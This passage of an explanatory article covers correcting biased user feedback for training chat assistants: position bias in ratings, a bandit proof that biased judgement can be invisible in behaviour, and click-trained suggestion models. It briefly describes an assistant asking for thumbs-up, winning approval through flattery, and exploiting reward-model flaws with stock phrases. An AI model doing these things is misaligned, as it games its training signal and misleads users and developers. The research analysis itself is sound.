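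Correcting by turn fails here too, because the reply itself changes how likely users are to rate it, as if the wording of a search result could move it to the top of the page. Dividing 0.06 by the usual mid-conversation r of 0.02 gives an impossible approval rate of 300%. The right divisor is 0.10, but the analyst can know that only by measuring how this kind of reply affects the chance of a rating.

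An assistant could also learn to ask for a thumbs-up. If the request raised r from 0.02 to 0.20, it would multiply the reply's thumbs-up rate by ten without making the reply any better.

The company could reduce this problem by asking for ratings after randomly chosen replies, so that when the question appears no longer depends on the reply. But users could still ignore the question, and someone who has just read a farewell may already have closed the app. The company would then have to correct for who answers.

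Even a perfect correction would only recover how many users approve of a response, and an assistant can win approval by flattery. Suppose 70% of users approve of honest criticism of their business plan and 90% approve of praise. If the criticism comes at the end of a conversation and the praise in the middle, their thumbs-up rates are 0.07 and 0.018, so training on the raw data would favour the criticism. Dividing by r, which is 0.1 at the end and 0.02 in the middle, recovers the true approval rates, but training on those would favour the praise. Correcting clicks for position can promote clickbait in the same way.

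### Can behaviour reveal a distorted judgement?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is sometimes impossible to detect from users' behaviour alone that their judgements are distorted. The paper uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a user repeatedly chooses among options that each have a fixed but unknown chance of success. The user holds a range of beliefs about each option's success rate, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. After seeing whether it succeeded, the user updates those beliefs. An observer sees only the choices.

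A user with a fixed bias sees a real success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If option k really succeeds with probability μ_k, this user sees it succeed with probability:

ν_k = u × μ_k + v × (1 − μ_k)

The table applies two biases to the same four options. The researchers simulated the first case. The last column uses another pair of values from their experiments.

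| Option | Real success rate | Rate the user sees, u = 0.75 and v = 0.15 | Rate the user sees, u = 0.30 and v = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.625 |

The biased user behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom the rates in the second or third column of numbers are the real ones. The proof follows the two users round by round:

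1. They start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of choosing each option.
2. If they choose option k, each sees a success with probability ν_k. For the biased user this is partly misperception, and for the other it is the truth.
3. If they have made the same choices and seen the same results, they hold the same beliefs, so their next choices have the same probabilities too.

The two users are therefore equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, however long the observer watches. Any method that relies on choices alone must misclassify at least one of them at least half the time. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, standard classifiers did no better than guessing.

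Even an honest thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every choice would not let an observer tell the users apart, because the proof covers what they think they saw as well as what they chose. An observer who knew the real outcomes could learn more, so a company that can check whether a booking went through or a program ran correctly is in a much better position than one that has only its users' reactions.

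The harm from the ambiguity depends on the bias. With the first pair of values, the user misjudges every option's success rate but still ranks C highest and A lowest, while with the second, the user reverses the order. A system that learned this second user's preferences from behaviour would recommend A, the worst option, and the log would contain no sign of the mistake.

### Making options fail on purpose

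Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias. A user with this bias notices every success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. They can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 users got stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time, although better ones were available.

An observer can expose this bias by making the user's favoured option fail many times in a row and then watching what the user chooses. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches, while a strongly biased one explains them away and stays. The researchers prove that a limited number of failures can identify the bias to any desired accuracy, if the user starts out confident enough in the option relative to the strength of the bias.

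In one simulated case, the proof guaranteed 95% accuracy within 260 rounds, but about 16 were enough when the observer also dictated the user's choices. Another version let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it. This took about 27 rounds, but unbiased users had 9.6 forced failures on average instead of 16.1.

The test can fail when the bias is fixed. For example, a user who recognizes every failure but overlooks a quarter of successes (u = 0.75, v = 0) sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user does, so the observer learns nothing from it. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently, but the theorem does not give the number of forced failures the observer would need. A weaker confirmation bias is also harder to detect. In one such case, the gentler test had not reached its target after 600 rounds, while the version that dictated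 choices needed about 24. It is still unknown whether an observer could identify confirmation bias just by watching.

Real conversations differ greatly from this model. An assistant writes new replies instead of offering the same few options with fixed success rates, and people's goals change as they talk. The observer in the theorem also only has to distinguish between two known types of user. Someone who keeps using an assistant after 16 bad answers may be biased, or they may be patient or have no alternative. They may even be right that it is usually reliable, since the observer arranged the failures.

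To run this test, a company would have to deliberately give bad answers to people, including those with no bias, and some of them might act on those answers. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, and that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". They recommend low-stakes studies in which people consent to take part and can check the evidence against their beliefs, though identifying a bias this way would not correct it.

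### Lists of suggested questions

Click models apply more directly to the short lists of follow-up questions or requests that many chat assistants show, which the user can send with one tap. These are separate items in known positions, much like search results, although a language model writes new ones each time.

*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Cici, a ByteDance assistant that shows three suggestions. Users tended to click the first one because of its position, so the researchers built training pairs only from clicks on the second or third. Each pair recorded that the user preferred the clicked suggestion to one higher up. This is very close to the "Click > Skip Above" rule that Joachims and colleagues proposed for search, and it also assumes that people read from the top.

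The filter can introduce its own bias. If the assistant usually puts the most obvious question first, the filter discards every click on that question and keeps the cases where users passed over it. The reward model could then learn that obvious questions are unpopular, even if they get most of the clicks.

Yin and colleagues trained their reward model on 950,000 pairs and used it, along with other rewards, to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. In a seven-day test, the final version's suggestions had a click rate 34% higher than those of a prompted model. Fine-tuning on click data without a reward model had already raised the rate by 25%. In 100 test conversations, graders also counted 80 more useful suggestions from the final version than from the prompted model. No test compared training with and without the position filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

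The reward model also overrated stock phrases. It gave high scores to "Make it more engaging" whether the user had asked for ten questions about computers, a definition of honesty for young children or an oath in Tagalog. To stop the assistant from exploiting such flaws, the researchers added rewards for variety and brevity, and a penalty for text that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write.

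Baidu used a model of clicks instead of a filter. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict clicks from the conversation, the suggestion and its position. They had a language model write several lists of suggestions for each conversation, added up the predicted clicks for each list, and trained the language model to prefer high-scoring lists to low-scoring ones. The table shows the results for general follow-up questions. GPT-4o scored diversity, and a higher score means less repetition.

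| Training signal | Change in click rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 85.6 |
| Raw clicks | −1.4% | 83.9 |
| Predicted clicks | +60.2% | 65.7 |
| Full method, with a reward for diversity | +70.4% | 86.0 |

Raw clicks were useless here. Predicted clicks appeared to help enormously, but they made the suggestions repetitive. Accounting for position probably explains only part of the improvement over raw clicks, because the predictor also smooths out the randomness of individual clicks, though its predictions got worse when position was removed from its inputs.

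Min and colleagues report large live tests, but the evaluation they describe uses 10,000 logged queries. They do not explain how they counted clicks on newly written suggestions. If the predictor supplied those clicks, the gains partly show that training raised the score it was designed to raise. The researchers also acknowledge that some position bias may remain.

An assistant could measure that bias directly by shuffling its suggestions. Shuffling only three suggestions should inconvenience users much less than shuffling a page of search results. The resulting estimates would show which questions people want to ask next, but not whether the answers help them.
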